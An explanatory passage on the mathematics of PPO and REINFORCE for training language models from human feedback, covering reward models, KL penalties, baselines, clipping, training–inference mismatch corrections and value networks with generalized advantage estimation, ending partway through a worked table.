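# PPO and REINFORCE for training language models on human feedback

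## From human comparisons to a reward and a policy gradient

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning algorithms used to adjust a language model so that it produces responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. PPO followed in 2017 and became known for its use in video games, including Dota 2. Both came to be used on language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training procedure that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as one part of today's "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. A newer part of post-training uses the same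 family of algorithms to reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far. The product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text. For a prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses $y$:

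$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy. Given a score for each response the policy produces, PPO and REINFORCE both compute a direction in which to move $\theta$.

### Three stages of training

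The usual procedure has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied a learned reward and PPO to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used all three stages to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

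Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and raises the probability of example responses written by people. The resulting supervised model can already do the task. However, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that maximising the likelihood of human text does not distinguish grave errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing the other of two synonyms. It also puts probability on every human example, including the poor ones. Good examples are also hard to write, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, observes that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

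The next stage collects comparisons between responses rather than scores. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while comparisons were almost as useful as scores in their synthetic tests. Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

The reward model is a network trained on the human comparisons to give any finished response a single score. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO or REINFORCE updates the policy. The purpose of the reward model is to let this stage run without human labels. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained their policy on two million prompt-response pairs, on tasks with as few as 5,000 human comparisons.

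### Turning comparisons into a score

Stiennon and colleagues built the reward model from the supervised model by adding an output layer that produces one number, $r(x,y)$. For each pair of responses that a person compared, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality, and that the probability of a person preferring one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in quality. The reward model's scores estimate this quality, so the difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a person will prefer the first response to the second. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's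 choice. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Because people only compare responses to the same prompt, the amount added can also differ between prompts, such as 10 for one and 3 for another. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data average zero. The arbitrary zero causes problems once the score is used to compute a policy gradient.

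### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

The obvious objective for the last stage is the expected score of the policy's responses. On its own it works badly, because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to responses of a certain kind, and a policy free to go anywhere can find responses that score well and read badly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the supervised model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

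$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The expectation runs over prompts and over responses that the policy samples. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over those responses of $\log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. Since the divergence is itself an average over sampled responses, one can fold it into the reward of each:

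$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses $2.3\beta$ points.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its output close to the text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep continuations coherent and on topic in a task where people judged only their style.

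A recent tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), gives the exact solution to this objective. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, if one response scores 2 points above another, its odds against the other are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they are under the reference policy. Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, because that requires a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues worked with continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than $10^{112}$ responses. Instead, one can sample some responses, score them, and improve the policy a little at a time.

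### One action or many

Reinforcement learning needs to know what counts as an action, and text generation admits two descriptions.

In the token-level description, each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds one token to it. Stiennon and colleagues describe their PPO training this way. The reward model scores only finished responses, so the reward for every token before the last is just that token's share of the KL penalty, and the full score is added at the end.

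In the response-level description, the policy takes one action per episode. It receives a prompt $x$ and generates a complete response $y$, and the episode ends with the reward $R(x,y)$. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout.

Training has the same objective under both descriptions. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalties on individual tokens add up to the penalty on the whole response. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, which would make the two objectives differ, but language-model training almost always omits discounting. Lambert explains that the score applies to the response as a whole, and there is no principled reason to give its early tokens less credit.

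Response-level and token-level algorithms differ in how they assign credit within a response. Suppose a summary opens well and then invents a fact, and the reward model gives it a low score. A response-level algorithm applies the same penalty to every token, making even the good opening less probable. A token-level algorithm can try to identify where the summary went wrong and concentrate the penalty there. The reward model scores only the finished text, which doesn't show where the error is, so PPO trains another network, the value network, to predict from a partial response how much reward is still to come.

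Some published descriptions mix the bandit and token-level views. Ouyang and colleagues call their setting a bandit environment but apply the KL penalty at each token and train a value network.

### The policy gradient

Fix one prompt. The quantity to increase is the expected reward, a sum over all responses:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The gradient of $J$, written $\nabla J$, is the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. Treating $R$ as a fixed number for now, differentiation gives $\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is correct and useless, since it is again a sum over every possible response, and $\nabla \pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution from which one could sample. The way out is a fact about logarithms, the log-derivative identity:

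$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta = \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$$

Substituting the right-hand side puts the probability back into the sum, and a sum weighted by probabilities is an average:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

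An average can be estimated from samples. In its simplest form, REINFORCE samples a response from the policy, finds the direction in parameter space that would make this response more probable, and steps in that direction in proportion to the reward. It uses the reward only as a number, so it doesn't need to differentiate through the reward model or the discrete choice of words.

$R$ depends on $\theta$ because its penalty contains $\log \pi_\theta$. This adds the term $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$ to the gradient, but the term is zero because probabilities sum to one: $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta] = \sum_y \pi_\theta \cdot \nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$.

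The same line of algebra has a more important use. Take any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response, and subtract it from the reward. The change in the average gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\,b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

We can therefore subtract a number, called a baseline, from the reward, and the gradient estimate will still point in the right direction on average. The baseline can vary with the prompt and, in the token-level description, with the tokens already written, but it can't depend on the token whose probability is about to change. With a sensible baseline, the reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected.

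### An example with two responses

A toy example shows why people use baselines. A prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 3 and B with reward 1, and there is no KL penalty. The policy has a single parameter, a logit $z$, with $\pi(A) = \sigma(z)$, and currently gives A probability 0.2 and B probability 0.8. The expected reward is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (3-1) = 0.32$. The derivative is positive because raising $z$ makes A, the better response, more probable.

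An algorithm that learns from samples cannot do this calculation. Instead, it draws one response and multiplies that response's reward by the derivative of its log-probability. This derivative is 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B.

| | Probability | Reward | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sampled | 0.2 | 3 | 2.40 | 1.28 |
| B sampled | 0.8 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
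| Mean | | | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Variance | | | 1.08 | 0.23 |

Both columns average 0.32, consistent with the proof. Without a baseline, four draws in five push the policy the wrong way. B is the worse response, but its reward is positive, so sampling it makes it more probable, and only the occasional large update from sampling A corrects this. Subtracting 1.4 makes B's reward negative, so both draws push towards A. The variance, the average squared distance of the estimate from its own mean, drops from about 1.08 to 0.23. Averaging independent samples divides the variance by their number, so the estimate without the baseline needs nearly five times as many samples for the same precision.

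The reward model's zero is arbitrary, so adding 10 to both rewards fits the human comparisons equally well. The true gradient is still 0.32, but the variance without a baseline rises to about 25. With the expected reward (now 11.4) as the baseline, the variance stays at 0.23.

The expected reward is a natural baseline but not the best possible one. In this example, a baseline of 2.6 would eliminate the variance, because both draws would return exactly 0.32, but finding that baseline requires already knowing the answer. In practice, even the expected reward is unknown and has to be estimated, using a running average of past rewards, the average reward of other responses to the same prompt (the method called RLOO), or the prediction of a value network.

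### Bias, variance and the dispute

A baseline reduces variance without adding bias, the gap between the average of an estimate and the true gradient, and its only drawback is the computation it requires. Other methods of reducing variance do add bias. Using more samples reduces variance but not bias.

Suppose that in the same example a network predicts a reward of 2 for A, when the true reward is 3, and the algorithm uses this prediction in place of the reward. With the baseline still at 1.4, the gradient estimates are 0.48 for A and 0.08 for B. Their variance is only 0.026, about a ninth of what it was, but their mean is 0.16, half the true gradient, and averaging more samples does not remove this bias. A single biased estimate still has a lower mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias) than a single unbiased one, 0.05 against 0.23. The errors are equal when eight samples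 are averaged, and with more than eight the unbiased estimate is better.

A value network can serve as a baseline or as a substitute for rewards that the policy has yet to collect. Its errors, even large ones, don't change the average gradient when it is a baseline, but they do bias the gradient when it is a substitute. Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of his course on post-training that the total reward of the response has the highest variance and no bias, while a signal built from one step's reward and the value network's next prediction has low variance and some bias. PPO normally mixes the two using generalized advantage estimation, in which a setting controls the proportions.

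Advocates of PPO and REINFORCE disagree about whether to add a value network and clipping to the policy gradient. The argument for adding them is that policy gradients are noisy, and large steps on noisy gradients can ruin a policy. The value network reduces the noise in the estimates, and clipping removes the incentive for large changes in any one update. PPO is also considerably more demanding to run, because it can require four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network) and has to train the value network alongside the policy. Liu and colleagues attribute PPO's dominance in the early large systems to its ability to follow a learned reward while controlling how far the policy drifts.

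In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue instead that a plain policy gradient with a good baseline is enough. They say the evidence that REINFORCE is too noisy for text came from models that started from random or weak initialisations. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, they argue, a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients vary less than they could in theory, and reducing that variance further does not justify the added bias. Zeng and colleagues (October 2026) report that practitioners use both PPO and REINFORCE.

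In the toy example, the biased estimate was better below eight samples and worse above. That threshold depended only on the spread of the unbiased estimate and the size of the network's error. For a real language model, both have to be measured, so the choice between the estimates can't be made from the mathematics alone.

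## The case for PPO: small steps on reused samples

A plain policy gradient method uses each sample once. Its formula averages over responses from the current policy, and each step changes that policy, so the algorithm discards the samples and draws new ones. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) considered this a waste of data and wanted to take several steps on each batch. They warned that repeating the ordinary step on the same samples has little justification and often leads to "destructively large policy updates". They designed PPO to reuse samples while keeping the policy close to the one that produced them.

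Generating samples takes a lot of machine time for language models too. A model writes a response one token at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes a reinforcement-learning stage in which 44 of the 60 machines generated responses and 16 trained the policy.

### Reweighting old samples

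Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the responses in a batch. After one or more updates, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ gives their tokens different probabilities. PPO tracks the change with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Multiplying by this ratio turns an average over the old policy's samples into an average over the new policy's, since $\sum \pi_{\text{old}} \cdot (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}) \cdot A = \sum \pi_\theta A$, where $A$ is the advantage. Statisticians call this importance sampling. In the earlier example with two responses, A had probability 0.2 and advantage 1.6, and B had probability 0.8 and advantage −0.4. Suppose an update raises A's probability to 0.4. The ratios are then 2 for A and 0.75 for B, and the reweighted average over the old samples is $0.2 \times 2 \times 1.6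 - 0.8 \times 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.4$, which equals the increase in expected reward from 1.4 to 1.8.

The identity holds for the average over all possible samples, but a real batch is finite and its advantages are noisy estimates. If a token with probability 0.01 happens to appear in a good response, the reweighted objective keeps increasing as the token's probability rises, up to a probability of 1 and a ratio of 100. Even with perfect advantages, token-level ratios leave an error, because they correct for the change in the next token's probability but not for the change in how often the preceding text occurs. Both problems grow as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

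An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), dealt with this by maximising the reweighted objective under a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Schulman and colleagues found TRPO complicated, and it does not work with some common network designs, such as those where the policy and value network share parameters. PPO replaces the hard limit with a change to the objective, so an ordinary gradient optimiser can maximise it.

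### One iteration on a language model

PPO alternates between collecting responses and training on them. On a language model, one iteration goes as follows.

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. The program stores the probability that the policy gave to each token it chose. These stored numbers are the denominators of the ratios.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the reference model computes its own probability for every token.
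3. The program sets the token-level rewards: $-\beta \log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for every token, plus the reward model's score on the last.
4. The program combines these rewards with the value network's predictions to estimate an advantage for every token.
5. The program shuffles the batch and splits it into minibatches. For each minibatch it recomputes the token probabilities under the current policy, forms the ratios, and takes one gradient step on the clipped objective described below. It also moves the value network's predictions towards the returns by reducing their squared error. It may pass over the whole batch several times, with the stored probabilities and the advantages held constant.
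6. The updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the cycle starts again with new responses.

In step 3, suppose a response has three tokens whose log-ratios to the reference model are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a score of 2. The token rewards are then −0.05, 0.02 and 1.97. They add up to 1.94, which is the score minus the penalty for the whole response.

Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. A single pass over the batch can include several steps. If a batch of 512 responses is split into four minibatches, one pass uses each response once and makes four updates, but the last three updates use responses sampled before the policy changed.

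### The clipped objective

For each token, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$ and a ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$. Schulman and colleagues suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Inside this range the two terms are equal, so clipping has no effect. The table shows the four cases outside the range for a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it.

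| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Zero |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the probability |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Zero |

In the first row, the token was good and the policy has already made it 30% more probable. The minimum is the clipped term, which is the constant 1.2 and so has no gradient, and this token no longer contributes to raising its own probability. In the second row, the token has the same ratio but was bad. Its probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because updates for other tokens changed the same parameters. The minimum is the unclipped term, and its gradient pushes the probability back down. The other two rows mirror these. The gradient is zero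 only when the probability has already moved far enough in the direction given by the sign of the advantage.

Taking the minimum keeps the gradient nonzero in the second and third rows. With the clipped term alone, every ratio outside the range would give a zero gradient, and the update could not correct a token whose probability had moved the wrong way. The minimum also makes the objective a lower bound, which Schulman and colleagues call pessimistic, on the unclipped objective.

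Clipping stops a token from pushing its own ratio further past the limit, but it doesn't keep the ratio within the limit. One large step can carry the ratio well past 1.2, and gradients from other tokens can keep pushing it. The objective in the second row also has no lower bound, so a token with a negative advantage would have ten times as much weight in the gradient at a ratio of 10 as at a ratio of 1. The training library verl therefore drops these tokens once their ratio passes 3.

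Because the clipping range applies to a ratio, its effect depends on the token's starting probability. A token at 0.001 reaches the upper limit of 1.2 when its probability rises to 0.0012, whereas a token above 0.83 can't reach it. Lambert points out that clipping can therefore remove the gradient for rare but important tokens, such as the first word of a reasoning step that the policy rarely takes. DAPO, a later variant, raises the upper limit to 1.28 so that the probabilities of such tokens can rise further before they are clipped.

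In 2017, the evidence for clipping came from control problems. Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robotics tasks, three times each, and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. The reweighted objective without clipping averaged −0.39, because it ended far below random on one task. With clipping it averaged 0.76 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty between the old and new policies instead of clipping scored 0.74. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, and ACER, a more complicated algorithm, in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19, so PPO's advantage was faster learning rather than better final performance. The robotics policies were tiny networks that started from random parameters, so these results are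 weak evidence about the step size that a pretrained language model can tolerate.

### The sampling policy and the reference model

PPO for language models compares the current policy with two earlier ones. Clipping uses the sampling policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which the algorithm replaces at every iteration, and the KL penalty uses the frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Clipping alone would let the policy move any distance over many small steps. A token that starts at probability 0.10 and grows by a factor of 1.2 per iteration stays within the clipping range every time, yet after ten iterations its probability is 0.62. The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model in total. If the reference model still gives the token a probability of 0.10, each use of it now reduces the reward by $\beta \log 6.2$, or about $1.8\beta$.

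### The first update is a plain policy gradient

At the first update after sampling, the current policy and the sampling policy are the same, so $\rho_t = 1$ for every token and clipping has no effect. The gradient of the ratio is $\nabla \rho_t = \rho_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which at this point is just $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. PPO's gradient for the token is therefore

$$A_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

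The first update on each batch is the plain policy gradient with the same advantages. Lambert notes that a developer who takes only one gradient step per batch can therefore leave out the clipping. PPO then differs from REINFORCE only in using a value network to compute the advantages. Clipping can matter only from the second update onwards, and ablation studies in 2024 tested how often it does so on language models.

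### When another policy wrote the samples

The argument that the ratio starts at 1 assumes that the policy being trained wrote the responses, which was not true of much of the large-scale training in 2025 and 2026.

One reason is asynchronous training. Reasoning models can generate 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per response, and a system that waits for the longest response in each batch leaves most of its hardware idle. Developers therefore let some machines generate continuously while others train, so the finished responses come from older versions of the policy. INTELLECT-3's training system loads new parameters into the generating machines in the middle of a response, so the end of a response may come from a newer policy than its beginning. Without these mid-response updates, each training step took more than twice as long. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter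 model Ring-1T, describes a similar scheme that stores unfinished responses for the updated policy to complete. This scheme made generation about 2.5 times faster and the whole training step about 1.5 times faster.

The other reason is that one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) traces the mismatch to the programs adding in different orders. The average gap in token probability is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found gaps as large as 1.0 for a few tokens, where one program assigns a probability of about 1 and the other about 0. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues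 (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through, which affects all later layers.

The full ratio between the current policy and the program that wrote the token is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\rho\ \text{(change in parameters)}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{infer}}_{\text{old}}}}_{k\ \text{(difference in software)}}$$

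Suppose the inference software assigned a token a probability of 0.10, the training software assigns it 0.11 with the same parameters, and updates have since raised this to 0.13. Then $k = 1.1$, $\rho = 1.18$ and the full ratio is 1.3. PPO applied to $\rho$ would not clip the token, but a program that used the inference software's 0.10 as the denominator would, partly because of a rounding difference.

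### Why a small mismatch matters

The proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged relied on $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta] = 0$, which holds only for samples from $\pi_\theta$. In the example with two responses, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. If the policy gives A probability 0.2 but the sampler draws it with probability 0.25, the average derivative is $0.25 \times 0.8 - 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.05$ instead of zero. Adding 10 to both rewards would then add 0.5 to the gradient estimate, even though the true gradient stays at 0.32.

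Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this term the drift and show that it is zero only when the sampler and the trained policy match. A baseline for the whole response does not remove the drift, because the expected advantage is still positive partway through a response that is going well. Weighting each sample by its ratio does remove it, as does their method, score centering, which subtracts the sampler's average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ (0.05 in the example) from each token's gradient. Both methods work with REINFORCE as well as PPO and don't need a value network.

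Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested the two sources of mismatch separately. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on an arithmetic puzzle, which it solved 8.2% of the time at the start. In one condition, the sampler stored its numbers at low precision. In the other, the sampler kept the initial parameters throughout, an extreme case of staleness. The table gives the accuracy at the end of training.

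| Method | Low-precision sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the policy's own samples | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Plain policy gradient | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO, clipped against the policy at the start of each batch | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Ratio weights, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Ratio weights and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

With the stale sampler, the plain policy gradient and PPO both destroyed the policy. PPO failed because the denominator of its ratio in these runs was the trained policy just before each batch, rather than the older policy that had generated the responses. The ratio therefore started at 1 on every batch, however old the samples were, and clipping limited only the four updates on that batch. Li and colleagues obtained 31.7% with a method that clips against the sampler's actual parameters. Their method also includes a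 form of score centering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the denominator. However, PPO did train with a stale sampler in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments.

The two sources also behave differently over time. In the runs of Li and colleagues, the low-precision error stayed at about 0.02 in log-probability per token, while the gap from stale parameters grew a hundredfold as the policy moved. Ratio weights handle this gap only while it is small. In a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, they stopped working after 11 steps. By then, a few tokens had such large ratios that the weighted batch carried less information than a fresh batch half its size. The remedy was to copy the new parameters to the sampler.

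### Masking the ratio

The exact correction for a difference in software multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio $k$, but it is often too noisy to use. Yu and colleagues measured $k$ on a mixture-of-experts model and found a few huge values. They calculated that these values made their bound on the squared error more than twenty times larger with the exact correction than with no correction. Practical methods accept some bias to reduce this noise. Truncated importance sampling keeps every token but caps its ratio, commonly at 2. Ratio masking drops any token whose ratio falls outside a set range.

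*Every Step Evolves* introduced a masking method called IcePop, which multiplies the clipped objective by

$$M(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } 0.5 \le k \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A token with probability 0.10 in the inference software and 0.13 in the training software has $k = 1.3$ and stays in the update with that weight. If the training software gives it 0.60 or 0.04, the token contributes nothing. The method drops the token instead of capping its weight because a ratio of 6 between two copies of the same model probably reflects a numerical fault, and a cap of 2 would still give that token double weight.

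Masking and clipping both set gradients to zero, but under different conditions. PPO's clipping depends on the sign of the advantage and preserves updates that bring the ratio $\rho$ back towards 1. IcePop also clips on $\rho$, but adds a mask that drops any token whose $k$ is out of range, regardless of the advantage. The mask's range is much wider than the clipping range because its purpose is to discard bad data rather than to keep steps small. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two ideas in a single mask that always keeps a token when $A(\rho - 1) \le 0$, which is when the update would bring the ratio back towards 1, and restricts only the other tokens.

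The developers of Ring-1T added the IcePop mask to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that keeps the clipping but replaces the value network with a comparison among responses to the same prompt. Training was stable with the mask, but without it the gradients and the gap between the two programs grew rapidly. On a smaller model, training with IcePop also led to a higher score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than truncated importance sampling did. The INTELLECT-3 team calls a two-sided mask critical because the mismatch could otherwise crash a run after several days. They also discard a whole response if any of its tokens has a ratio below 0.00001.

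Yu and colleagues dispute both the lower limit and the fixed upper one. A ratio below 1 cannot inflate the variance, so discarding those tokens only adds bias. A fixed upper limit mostly affects tokens the policy was unsure about. If the two programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of 3, then $k$ is 2.8 for a token with probability 0.10 in the training software but only 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99. They propose a cap that tightens as the token's probability rises, which had the best average score over five mathematics benchmarks on all three models they tested.

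It is also unclear how much any such correction can help. In the *Beyond Precision* experiments, truncation and masking sometimes only postponed the collapse, and the paper recommends lowering the learning rate on a schedule instead. Li and colleagues' results give this some support for stale samples. In their runs, the policy's movement away from its sampler depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps the policy took to move the same distance.

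Some recent work drops PPO's clipping and keeps only the mask. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) train language models with both PPO and GRPO, masking tokens when the full ratio of the current policy's probability to the inference software's falls outside 0.5 to 5. Their PPO still has a value network and makes more than one update per round of sampling. But a good token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, which would lose its gradient under the 2017 objective, keeps it until the probability passes 0.50.

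## What the value network does and how it fails

At every token of a response, PPO's value network predicts the reward still to come, and PPO turns these predictions into advantages. Let $s_t$ stand for the prompt plus all tokens before position $t$, and $r_t$ for the token-level reward at that position. The quantity to predict is

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \mid s_t\big]$$

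The value of a partial response is the average reward over all the ways the current policy might finish it. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy would finish a half-written solution correctly seven times in ten, the value of that half-written solution is 0.7.

### A language model that outputs a number

The value network is a language model, often as large as the policy. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build one, which is to take the supervised model or the reward model and replace the layer that produces next-token probabilities with one that produces a single number. Because the model reads from left to right, one pass over a finished response gives a prediction at every token, each based only on the text up to that point. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters so that its updates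 would not damage the policy, and they also tested this choice.

Training reduces the squared error between the prediction and a target $G_t$, averaged over the tokens in the batch:

$$L(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the value network's parameters. The simplest target is the total reward received after position $t$ in the response. Each response gives only one noisy sample of the reward that can follow a given beginning, but the mean of the targets minimizes the squared error, so training moves the network's prediction towards the average reward over continuations.

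Many implementations clip this loss as well. They compute a second squared error, using the new prediction clipped to within 0.2 of the prediction made before the update, and take the larger of the two errors. Once a prediction has moved 0.2 towards a distant target, its gradient is zero until the next batch.

The reward model has almost the same architecture as the value network, but it stays frozen while PPO runs. It also outputs a number at every token, but its training used only the last one. The value network learns from the rewards for the policy's own responses, including the KL penalties, so its target changes whenever the policy does. As the policy gets better at finishing summaries, the same half-written summary becomes more valuable, although the reward model's score for any finished summary stays the same.

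### From predictions to advantages

If the predictions are right, the change from one token to the next measures how good the token was. The one-step error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which language-model training normally sets to 1. The value after the last token is zero, because no reward remains.

A three-token response might receive a final reward of 1 with no KL penalty. The network predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.8 before the second and 0.6 before the third. The one-step errors are $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ and $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The first token raised the predicted reward, the second lowered it, and the final reward after the third was higher than the last prediction.

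The one-step error depends heavily on the next prediction, which may be wrong. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots, adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. In the example it gives these advantages:

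| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
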